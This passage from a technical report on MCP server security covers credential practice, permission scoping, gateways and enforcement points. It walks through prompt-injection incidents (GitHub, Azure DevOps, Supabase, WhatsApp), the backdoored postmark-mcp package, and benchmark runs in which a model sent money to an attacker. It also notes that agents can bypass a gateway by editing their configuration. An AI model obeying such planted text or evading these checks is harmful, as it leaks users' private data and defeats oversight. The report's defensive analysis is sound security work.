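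The broker also has to hold the only usable copy of each credential, because an agent that finds another copy can bypass the broker. The audit reported in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in shell startup files, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

### How MCP servers handle credentials now

Practice is far behind these designs. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports on a study of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived and rarely replaced, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Servers took 79% of API keys from environment variables.

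These figures are rough, and Astrix sells products that manage credentials. It had a language model read each project's README file, the introduction for users, but didn't examine code or running servers. The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. The total of 5,200 also seems to be the number of repositories Astrix downloaded. About 30% of those turned out not to be real servers, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000. The main finding still holds, since static credentials would be more common than OAuth even if every unidentified credential were OAuth.

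Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, probed live servers on the internet instead. Of 7,973 servers, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used static tokens or API keys. The Astrix study looked mainly at the credentials that servers need for the services behind them, while Zhou and colleagues looked at what remote servers require from clients, so the higher share for OAuth doesn't show that practice has improved since the Astrix study.

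Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations without obvious sensitive data, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. They also fully tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, though they could test only servers that let clients register themselves, which may not be typical. In a smaller sample, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth and that some static tokens were predictable or empty.

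### Services that offer only coarse permissions

Developers often have no better option than a long-term API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools require these keys because the services they connect to don't support OAuth. Other services support OAuth but offer only very broad scopes.

A company can partly work around this by giving the agent a separate account with less access. It can also put the broad key in a broker that permits only certain operations. The service would still accept the key for everything, so the broker becomes the enforcement point, and the company has to make sure the agent can't get the key any other way.

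### Tasks that nobody can fully foresee

Narrow permissions are useful only if they cover what the task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict permissions from descriptions of office tasks. Compared with granting every permission, limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%, and adding the model's predictions reduced it by 84.4%. But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan set in advance for practical use.

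Alternatively, an agent can start with few permissions and gain or lose others during the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that does this for coding agents. A written contract for each task lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is always forbidden, and which events end a temporary grant. If the agent asks to edit a second file and the contract allows it, PORTICO issues a handle for that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and rejects any later attempt to use it. The agent can't extend the grant by claiming that it needs more time.

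To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to use the old grant, the comparison system allowed it in all 10 runs and PORTICO in none. This shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often attackers would exploit a leftover grant.

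Flexible grants also restored most of the usefulness lost under a fixed narrow grant. On a set of tasks that often required extra access, agents completed 21% with only their initial permissions, 87% with PORTICO's temporary grants and 97% with full access. Task completion fell further in some trials on real software projects, where agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no way to renew it. Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much work that takes.

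Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible approach called elastic least privilege. The agent has a small baseline of permissions and can lease more, up to a limit set by its owner. In their example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Leases draw on a budget that refills over time. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

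Before any surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

```
cost per minute = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions)
```

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier s depends on how many of three things the session has: untrusted input, private data and the ability to change or send things. It is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the issuer refuses any credential that would add the third. Suppose the agent has read public comments, which are untrusted. Reading a public repository's code then uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds the ability to change things, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

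The agent sees these prices before it acts, so it might read first and return write access early. Whether models would respond this way is an open question, and the paper's worked example is a simulation.

The budget would limit the agent's exposure even if the model ignored the prices. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can spend at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units in 24 hours unless the owner approves more. That allows at most 5.4 repository-days of reading, compared with 200 repository-days every day for the broad token above. This limit applies only if the agent has no credentials outside the issuer's control.

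Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget "limits exposure rather than harm", since a leak can take seconds. In their simulated attack, a misled agent gained access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The ban on the dangerous combination, not the budget, stopped the agent from publishing what it had read.

### Permitted payments to the wrong account

The scope `payments:create` allows payments to the fraudster's account as well as to Harlow Paper's. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes can't fix this, because writing one for every combination of payee and amount is impractical, and some amounts depend on information the agent obtains during the task.

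Their system, PAuth, gives the user's task to each service involved. The service uses a language model once, at the start, to translate the task into the calls it should expect. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay Harlow Paper what the ledger shows the company owes, the payment server might expect this:

```
payment.create(
  account = ledger.query("Harlow Paper").account,
  amount  = ledger.query("Harlow Paper").amount_due)
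```

The ledger server signs the values it returns, so the payment server can verify where they came from. The fraudster's account number came from an email and has no such signature, so the payment server would prompt the clerk before paying. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. Ordinary scopes let through every call that changed only details such as the payee or amount.

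PAuth seems to address the supplier fraud more directly than the other credential designs, but it requires every service to adopt it and have access to a language model that translates tasks correctly. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the task is unambiguous, but the clerk's instruction to deal with anything routine is ambiguous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt could request broader authority than the user intended.

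*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a user signs a mandate that limits what an agent may buy. The user wants a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant's tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee, and the agent copies these terms into the mandate, which then permits a payment of $80 to anyone. To prevent this, the software that collects the user's signature has to display the exact maximum and the lack of a payee restriction. It must also reject the higher maximum and the missing payee restriction unless the user has explicitly approved them.

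Limits that are correct for each agent can still fail when several agents share a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item. If the user wanted only one item in total, the agents can still buy two, because both credentials are valid. Preventing this requires a shared record of the remaining quantity, with the check and the reservation made in a single step.

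Revocation can also come too late, because withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests the agent has already submitted. Once the assistant has sent the payment, only the bank can stop it, even if the clerk discovers the fraud a minute later.

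## The case for a gateway, and whether the place of enforcement matters

A gateway is an intermediary that receives an agent's tool calls, checks each one against the company's policy and passes on only those the policy allows. It can refuse a fraudulent payment before the money is sent, which is much easier than recovering it afterward. Supporters of gateways accept that MCP doesn't enforce policy, but they argue that it gives every tool call the same form, so one component can check calls to the mailbox, the ledger and the payment server.

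### One checkpoint for many tools

McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, argues for a gateway from the viewpoint of the engineers who run a company's shared infrastructure. Developers often connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before those engineers could ask any questions. Under the older revision of MCP, a gateway had to reconstruct the session's context to judge a single call. Companies therefore let each team secure its own servers or built a custom proxy.

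The July 2026 revision removed the session, so a gateway can check each request separately. It also standardized on JSON Schema 2020-12 for describing a tool's arguments and results, which lets a gateway reject a malformed call before it reaches a production system. McLuckie argues that because every call to an MCP server is an agent acting for someone, the call is a well-defined place to check authority. The gateway can also exchange the person's token for one that gives the agent less power.

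McLuckie slightly overstates the change in writing that requests now carry their own identity. The client chooses the name it puts in a request, so a gateway still has to identify the caller from a token or key. Gateways were also possible before the revision. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that sits between an application and an MCP server and communicates with both over MCP, so it works with any unmodified MCP application. The stateless design mainly makes such intermediaries easier to run at scale.

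In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an open-source project called the Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft observes that MCP has no built-in check on whether this agent may call this tool, with these arguments, at this time. The toolkit adds one between the client and the servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them, evaluates each call against written rules, and inspects the results on the way back. The same rules can cover ordinary function calls and web requests if a developer routes them through the toolkit.

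Microsoft also tested the simpler alternative of putting the rules in the model's prompt, using 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. The model broke the rules on 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts (26.67%). The test was small and internal. It supports having a check outside the model, but the post gives only this baseline and doesn't measure how well the toolkit performs.

Some developers think MCP is best used as a gateway. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Sean Lynch, who values MCP mainly because it keeps the login process out of the model's context. Lynch suggests that the ideal MCP might be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else".

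### One payment through a gateway

Suppose the clerk's assistant connects to a gateway instead of the payment server. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes a free product from Tuskira that works this way: the agent registers the gateway as its MCP server, and the gateway holds the real credentials. The assistant has read the fraudster's email and makes this call:

```
{"name": "payment.create",
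 "arguments": {"supplier": "Harlow Paper",
               "account": "7734-0192",
               "amount": 4180}}
```

A careful gateway would process it in six steps:

1. **Identify the caller.** The gateway verifies the token and finds that the accounts assistant is acting for a particular clerk.
2. **Validate the message.** It compares the arguments with the tool's schema. A call with no amount would fail here, but the fraudster's account number has the right format, so this call passes.
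3. **Resolve the resource.** It looks up Harlow Paper in the company's supplier records and finds the approved account, 5510-2877. For a file tool, this step would establish which file the operation will really open, since an innocent-looking name may be a link to something else.
4. **Evaluate the policy.** It applies the company's written rule to the caller, the arguments and the supplier record.
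5. **Log the decision.** It records who called which tool, with what arguments, and why it allowed or refused the call.
6. **Forward or refuse.** It attaches the payment credential to an allowed call and sends it on. For a refused call, it returns an error to the agent, and the payment server never receives the request.

In an invented notation, the rule might be:

```
rule: pay-known-supplier
tool: payment.create
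allow_if:
  - caller.agent == "accounts-assistant"
  - caller.user.role == "payments-clerk"
  - args.account == supplier.approved_account
  - supplier.paid_today + args.amount <= 5000
default: deny
```

The third condition stops the fraud. The last condition requires the gateway to keep a running total. PolicyLayer, which promotes this kind of enforcement, gives a similar example with limits of $500 per charge and $10,000 per day.

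The rule works only because its author knew that the account number mattered. Many gateway checks are much coarser. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), the draft specification for the toolkit's gateway, describes four checks in order. The gateway first refuses tools on a deny list, then refuses tools missing from the allow list. Next it seeks approval for tools the company has marked as sensitive, and last it checks whether the agent has made too many calls. None of these checks compares the payee with a supplier record, so the fraudulent payment would pass unless the company wrote a further rule or the approver noticed the new account number.

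Policy checks add too little delay to be much of an objection. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, evaluating a rule takes under 0.1 milliseconds. When several agents verify each other's signatures across a network, each exchange should take 5 to 50 milliseconds, still far less than a model usually takes to respond.

### Dangerous defaults

A gateway also has to deny requests when something goes wrong, and the toolkit does this inconsistently. Microsoft requires every component to deny on error, but an empty allow list permits every tool. Microsoft also warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load policies, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". A strict mode, which Microsoft recommends for production, reverses this default.

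Tuskira's gateway has a different pitfall. Each request names a profile, which lists the tools the caller may use. Unless the company using it binds a key to one profile, the caller can choose any profile in a request header. A thief with a leaked key could then pick the most powerful one, according to Help Net Security. Binding the key limits the thief to the tools in that profile.

Such mistakes matter more in a gateway than in a single server because a gateway controls access to so many systems. Sierra, a company that builds AI agents, intends its gateway to connect internal agents to Slack, GitHub, Salesforce, the data warehouse and production systems. The project proved more complicated than Sierra expected. An attacker who took over a gateway like that might gain access to every system behind it.

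*Agent-Tool Proxy Modes* (2026), an unfinished draft at the IETF, the main internet standards body, sets common rules for intermediaries between agents and tools, such as gateways. It leaves MCP unchanged and applies only to products that claim to conform.

### Services behind the gateway

Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu, objects that a gateway leaves everything behind it trusted. The "zero trust" approach was meant to remove the assumption that a request is safe because of where it came from. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, Schwartz told a 2026 MCP conference that relying on a gateway brings that assumption back. He wants each service to have its own policy engine, with rules in Cedar, a policy language designed so that software can analyse the rules.

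This is a strong objection to relying on a gateway alone. If an attacker gets onto the internal network, or an employee connects an agent directly to the payment server, the gateway's rule never runs. A gateway can even weaken the service's own checks. If it calls the payment server with one powerful credential for everybody, the server can no longer distinguish the clerk's request from an intern's, and the gateway could become a confused deputy.

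But the services behind a gateway can still do their own checks. With the token exchange that McLuckie recommends, the payment server could receive a token that identifies both the clerk and the assistant, and could refuse a request that either one isn't allowed to make. Under Schwartz's alternative, someone has to keep the rules consistent across all the engines, and Schwartz acknowledges that the extra decision logs would take more effort to use. A company also can't install a policy engine inside a bank or mail service it doesn't run, so for those services the gateway may be the last point it controls.

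A gateway may also miss faults inside the servers. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, by an engineer who worked on a production system with many agents, recommends finding the "earliest trustworthy enforcement point" for each kind of failure. If a server passes an argument to a command shell in an unsafe way, the fix belongs in the server's code, because the call and its arguments may look valid at the gateway. If the server makes its own outbound requests with a broad credential, a gateway on the agent's side doesn't receive them, so network limits and narrower credentials are better controls.

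The article's gateway, much like the monitor Metere proposed, adds one check that MCP lacks. It fingerprints each server's tool definitions at registration and holds back any that later change. It accepts cosmetic changes automatically and sends only the others to a person, which limits consent fatigue. Even so, InfoQ says the gateway covers only two of four layers of MCP security, and those only partly.

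### Calls that avoid the gateway

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. Alcides Fonseca built an MCP proxy called Fronteira, which translates rules written in English into a formal language and applies them to each call. It can also track information between servers, so it could stop an agent from reading private data through one tool and sending it out through another. But Fonseca found that coding agents open files, browse the web and call APIs without using MCP, and concluded that because these interactions "bypass Fronteira", it is useless for day-to-day security in such an agent (*The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026)).

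Traffic to local MCP servers can also bypass a gateway. The clerk's ledger server uses the stdio transport, so a gateway elsewhere on the network doesn't receive its messages. The Trail of Bits program instead starts the server itself and relays its messages. That works until someone, possibly the agent, edits the client's configuration to start the server directly.

A company can address this by making the other routes useless. Within its own systems, Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind one gateway, and it uses network policies to restrict where those servers can connect. A company can also make the gateway its credential broker, so that the bank rejects any order the assistant sends directly. These are good measures, but they rely on the runtime and the credentials. They also do little to protect local files, which an agent can often read or delete without any key,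 so those files need a sandbox.

A dishonest client can also use routing headers to get around the policy, even when every call goes through the gateway. If the client puts `payment.list` in the header and `payment.create` in the body, a gateway that reads only the header will allow the request. A conforming MCP server must reject the mismatch, but the gateway would then depend on a check in a server it was supposed to protect. It is safer for the gateway to compare the header with the body, which it has to read anyway to apply a rule about accounts or amounts.

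### The same checks in two places

These arguments raise the question of whether a central runtime enforces rules better than a gateway and the services behind it. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built both and gave them the same rules. The rules are eight invariants, meaning conditions that should hold whatever the model does:

| Invariant | In practice |
|---|---|
| Descriptions grant no authority | A tool description can't give the assistant permission to pay anyone |
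| Approval can't replace permission | If the clerk approves an action that the assistant has no permission for, the system still refuses it |
| Checks use the real resource | The system checks the file or account that the operation will reach, not the caller's name for it |
| Permissions belong to one party | Another agent can't use the assistant's permission, but someone with properly delegated access can use their own |
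| Permissions are limited | Each covers particular operations on particular resources, and ends when it expires or someone revokes it |
| Transfers need a suitable destination | When stored data moves through the system's own channel, the system checks who owns it and whether the destination accepts that kind of data |
| Each refusal leaves a record | The log shows who attempted what and why the system refused, for this attempt and not an earlier one |
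| Requests match their context | Headers agree with the body, and an approval works once, for the request it was given for |

Liu compared four configurations. B0 only connects the agent to its tools. B1 adds common controls: resource ownership checks, approval prompts, a comparison of headers with the body, and scanners that warn about suspicious text but don't block it. B2 enforces all eight invariants in HCP, a central runtime that Liu designed. B3 also enforces all eight, but splits the work between a gateway and the service. The gateway establishes who is calling and validates approvals and headers, while the service identifies the real resource and checks permissions, stored data and transfers. B3 shares no policy or runtime code with HCP.

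A script then attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows in each configuration, with no model involved:

| Configuration | Violations that succeeded | Violations blocked | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0: connection only | 18 | 0 | 25 |
| B1: common controls, every prompt approved | 11 | 7 | 24 |
| B1: same controls, risky prompts declined | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| B2: central runtime | 0 | 18 | 25 |
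| B3: gateway and service | 0 | 18 | 25 |

B1's approximate controls blocked legitimate work as well as violations. Its ownership check refused a legitimate request to read another user's note because it could not recognize that the owner had delegated access. Declining every risky prompt stopped most of the violations but also 11 of the 25 legitimate workflows. One violation had no clear result in that setting because it involved repeating an approved write, and the system had declined the first write. Making the scanners block suspicious text reduced successful violations from 11 to 9 but stopped one or two more legitimate workflows, depending on the scanner.

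Liu also removed 16 checks from copies of HCP, one at a time. Nine of the removals allowed at least one violation. Removing the check that a matching permission exists had the largest effect, letting six violations through. Removing the comparison of headers with the body let two through, as did removing the check on who owns a reference to stored data. Six other removals let no additional violations through, but those copies of HCP failed tests written for the missing checks. For example, without the check on the real resource, a caller could read a note without authorization by giving a misleading name for it. Removing the log let no violations through, but it destroyed the evidence of what had happened.

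The perfect scores do not measure resistance to real attackers. Liu wrote the invariants, both implementations and the cases, and gave both designs the same permissions and data labels, so both were very likely to reject any case that violated an invariant. The result is still informative because two implementations of the same written rule can get its details wrong, and these did not. It also runs against Liu's interest as HCP's designer, since the simpler alternative did just as well.

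### Live models and refused calls

Liu next tested the two full designs with real models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, covering four kinds of work. Both designs allowed every read-only tool. For tools that change something, they allowed only the operations and target fields in the benchmark's solution to the task.

The attacks almost never worked, even without protection. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol received the hostile text in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted the attacker's goal. Without controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved the attacker's goal in four sessions: it transferred money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace, and sent a colleague a phishing link. With either design in place, no attack succeeded. The gateway and service blocked all seven calls aimed at an attacker's goal, and HCP blocked all three.

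Ten blocked calls are too few to estimate a rate, and the three against HCP all came from one session. Liu notes that the difference in successful attacks is not statistically significant. A follow-up with 24 new tasks, three more models and attacks that adapted after a failure produced no harmful attempts, so it couldn't measure prevention either. But when a model did try something harmful, the checks blocked it without having to recognize the attack.

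The follow-up is more useful for measuring how much work the controls prevent. With no attack present, the models completed 68 of 69 scored sessions without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and service, and 59 of 67 with HCP. With either set of controls, the models therefore failed to complete about one more session in ten.

In the first study, the two designs refused 40 calls that were unrelated to an attack. Most differed from the benchmark's solution in a date or time, a title, a city and postal code, or the name of a channel. It is hard to tell how many of those calls were legitimate. Liu re-examined all 241 refused writes from both studies and classified 219 as substantively different from the benchmark's solution and one as equivalent. Ignoring differences in format or capitalization wouldn't have prevented any of the refusals. But a meeting with a slightly different title may still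 suit the user, and Liu doesn't claim that the classification shows what users wanted.

Approving all the refused calls would have let four more attacks reach their goals. A real company would also have a harder time than Liu did, because it has no reference solution from which to copy the permissions for each task. It would probably have to grant more permissions, refuse more calls, or both.

Both designs added little delay. On a real MCP server, copying a file took 2.28 milliseconds without controls. The gateway-style checks added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds and HCP added 0.26 to 0.31. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds for one response, so neither delay would be noticeable. HCP also kept a record of every task and used 7.7 megabytes more memory after 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 for the gateway-style design. A busy company would have to delete or export those records regularly.

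### Secrets in ordinary arguments

Checking each call separately, in either location, doesn't prevent an agent from leaking data through a combination of permitted calls. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that reads a customer list and posts it to a public chat channel. The toolkit doesn't yet connect the two calls, though Microsoft plans policies that would.

Liu measured this gap with unmodified MCP servers and a fixed script of calls. Three approaches produced these results:

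| Workflow | Check each call | Limit the session after it reads a secret | Give the agent a handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to a permitted web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Save a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
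| Send a secret the agent already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret whose label is missing or wrong | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Under the middle approach, once the agent has read a secret, it can't send anything outside for the rest of the session, even data that doesn't contain the secret. Handles are more precise. The system keeps the secret and gives the agent only a reference, which the agent can pass to a destination that accepts that kind of data. This is a limited form of information-flow control, and it fails if the agent has the secret from another source. In its strictest form, it also stops the agent from showing the secret to a user who asks for it and is entitled to see it.

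HCP and the gateway-style design gave identical results in every row they shared. All the differences in the table come from the kind of check, not its location. Every approach needed correct labels.

### Where location still matters

Liu's experiment supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that two enforcement points with the same facts and rules can reach the same decisions. A company choosing between a central runtime and a gateway with checks in its services should probably put more effort into the rules than into that choice.

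The experiment doesn't show that a gateway alone is enough, because B3's service did much of the checking, which resembles what Schwartz recommends. It also doesn't test whether an agent could avoid either design. Liu assumes that the host is honest and that adapters, the code connecting each tool, describe their operations truthfully and access only what they declare. A malicious adapter running inside HCP could change the runtime's own records. Liu also doesn't claim to control direct access to the operating system or every route through an outside MCP server.

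Those assumptions cover most of what the location of enforcement affects in practice. Comparing account numbers gives the same answer at the gateway and at the payment server, but the server's check also covers an employee who connects to it directly. The gateway can cover several payment services with one rule, including those whose owners would never add it.

The gateway and the server also have different information. A gateway that handles both mail and payments can require a second approver when the session has already read an outside email. The payment server may have no record of that email. But only the payment server can check that an invoice is unpaid and mark it as paid in one step. If two assistants submit the same invoice at the same moment, a gateway that looks up the invoice before forwarding each call may find it unpaid both times.

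## Incidents in which a trusted connection stood in for access control

The supplier fraud is an invented example, but researchers and companies have reported real cases much like it since early 2025. In most of them, the system allowed whatever actions followed because the connection was genuine and the credential was valid. The GitHub, Azure DevOps, Supabase and WhatsApp cases were researchers' demonstrations, while the Asana, postmark-mcp, Mittwald and Chainstack cases affected real customers.

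### One credential for public and private code

GitHub's official MCP server connects an agent to a developer's account. The connection gave developers reason to trust the account and the server, but not what strangers write on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an issue.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on a test account with one public repository and several private ones, all accessible with the agent's credential. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server give it blanket access, which may include reading and writing in every repository. The researchers put malicious instructions in an issue in the public repository and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the issues. The agent followed the instructions, read the private repositories, and published details from them in a pull request,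 a proposed code change that anyone could read. These included the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

In this demonstration the tools were trustworthy and only the text of the issue was malicious, so the NSA isn't quite right to attribute the problem to malicious or compromised tools. The host, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

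Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing the server, because the server's code had no flaw. The company proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, which its own product can enforce. Once the agent had read the public issue, the rule would block any request to a private repository, but it would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories.

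A narrower token would have stopped the leak too. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub already let users create tokens limited to a single repository. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for many agents, but reading the issues in one public repository doesn't require access to any others. Neither control would help if a single repository contained both secrets and text from strangers.

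Fourteen months later, a similar attack worked on Microsoft's official server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Manifold Security. The agent connected under a code reviewer's identity and had all of that reviewer's permissions. Reviewers often have more access than the people whose code they review.

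In the demonstration, a contributor to one project opened a pull request with instructions in an HTML comment. Azure DevOps doesn't display these comments on its web page, but the MCP server passed the text to the agent. The agent started an automated process in a different project, read a confidential wiki page, and posted the page's contents where the contributor could read them. The reviewer's permissions allowed all these calls. The attack worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, but Manifold had set the agents to run tools without asking for approval.

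Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft had added it to the tools that return wiki pages and build logs, but not to the one that returns pull requests. Adding it to every tool would have made the attack less likely but not impossible, since the model could still follow instructions inside the markers.

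Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and didn't say whether it would change the code. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Such a review offers little protection when the reviewer can't see the hostile text. The Hacker News found no fixed release as of 21 July. In August, Microsoft (2026) recommended its hosted version of the server over the local one. That may not solve the problem, because Manifold tested only the local version and told The Hacker News that the cause was in the server's code.

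A credential limited to the project under review would have prevented the leak regardless of how the model behaved. A gateway rule blocking review agents from pipelines and wikis would also have worked. The Hacker News also suggests barring review agents from posting comments, but this is harder to adopt because many of them deliver their reviews as comments.

Manifold's demonstration dates from the same month as the models in Anthropic's commissioned tests, where attacks almost never succeeded. The results don't conflict, because a demonstration needs only one success, and The Hacker News doesn't report how many attempts Manifold made or which models it used.

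### A database key that bypassed the row rules

Supabase's hosted databases can apply row-level security, a set of rules that control which rows each user may read or change. For example, a customer who opens a support ticket might be able to read that ticket but not other customers' tickets.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. A developer connects the Cursor code editor to their company's database and asks for the latest support tickets. The connection is between a trusted developer and a trusted database, but the agent reads messages written by customers while using the `service_role` credential, which bypasses all row-level rules.

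One of those messages contains instructions. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the agent could then copy private data into a text field that the attacker could read. The customer had no permission to see that data, but the agent read it with the developer's key. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the support ticket plays the role of the file name.

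Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. In the GitHub and Azure DevOps cases, a single server supplied all three. Limiting an agent to one server therefore doesn't reliably prevent this combination.

After the demonstration, Supabase said it was working on tokens that customers could limit to particular services and to read-only access. It also planned clearer warnings and a model to detect injection attempts.

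The row-level rules were sound, but the credential bypassed them. A database account that could read support tickets but not private tables would have stopped the attack. Read-only access to the whole database would have blocked this route, which required the agent to write the stolen data into a ticket, but an agent with an email tool could still have emailed the data out.

Access is harder to control at a gateway here than in the GitHub case. A GitHub call gives the repository as a separate argument, which a simple rule can check. If an agent writes its own database queries, the gateway has to determine which tables and rows each query involves, which the database already does reliably.

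### Servers that changed after the user approved them

In the WhatsApp case, the hostile text came from another MCP server. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that offered a fact of the day. The user had approved both. Through the WhatsApp connection, the agent could read and send messages with the user's authority. The fact server had no access to WhatsApp.

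The fact tool had a harmless description when it was installed. The second time the fact server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions on how the agent should send WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. The agent did not need to call the fact tool, because the host put the tool's description into the model's input. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages, because the agent read them as the account's owner.

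The host asked the user for approval before sending the message, but the prompt showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the message looked like a short greeting because the rest of the text ran past the edge of the box. Even an attentive user could have approved it, so this is stronger evidence against approval prompts than a careless click would be.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent read the message, it leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder, and the researchers had to adapt their text. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

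Invariant Labs found that some hosts showed users a tool's description at first but didn't notify them when it changed. The NSA's warning about unapproved changes suggests that this was still a common problem in May 2026. A gateway that fingerprints tool definitions, like the one InfoQ describes, would have held back the new description, though not the hostile message in the later experiment. Checking the recipient would have stopped both attacks. If the user asks the agent to message a particular contact, the host can lock the recipient to that contact's number before the model reads anything else. Sandboxing the fact server wouldn't have helped, as Invariant Labs notes, because the attack worked entirely through the server's tool description.

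The postmark-mcp case was a real attack. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. The postmark-mcp package, published on the public software registry npm, let agents send email through Postmark with the user's credentials. Its name suggested a connection with the company, but Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm.

The package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the attacker. These emails could include invoices and password reset links. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025.

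The number of stolen emails is uncertain. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, wrote of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails". Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gives Koi's estimate as 3,000 to 15,000 emails, based on weekly downloads, but cautions that the true number may be smaller. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. A download doesn't show that anyone ran the malicious version, so Koi was more confident than the evidence allows.

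The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but installed copies kept working. Users had to remove the package themselves and replace any exposed credentials.

Most of the controls in the earlier sections would have missed this attack. The agent's request named only the right recipient, and the server added the extra one afterwards, so the request would have looked correct at a gateway between them. The attacker didn't need to change the tool's description, so a fingerprint of it could still have matched. Postmark delivers blind copies, so a sandbox allowing connections only to Postmark would have let them out. A narrower credential would still have needed permission to send email.

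A signature might have helped if users had insisted on one from Postmark. A signature alone would not have exposed the developer as a criminal, because the developer used a real name and had several legitimate projects, according to Expert Insights. The most direct protection is to install a specific version and review the code before accepting an update. A filter between the server and Postmark could also have caught the unexpected recipient.

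### Faults in the provider's own server

Lyons reports in The Register that Asana, which makes project management software, launched its MCP server on 1 May 2025. The connection identified the user, and the user's normal permissions were supposed to limit what the agent could access. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have exposed one organization's data to MCP users in another.

Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Nobody had attacked the server. Asana's notice to customers, quoted by UpGuard (2025), describes the exposure only as possible. Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, fixed the bug and reset all connections, so users had to reconnect (SANS NewsBites, *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data*, 2025).

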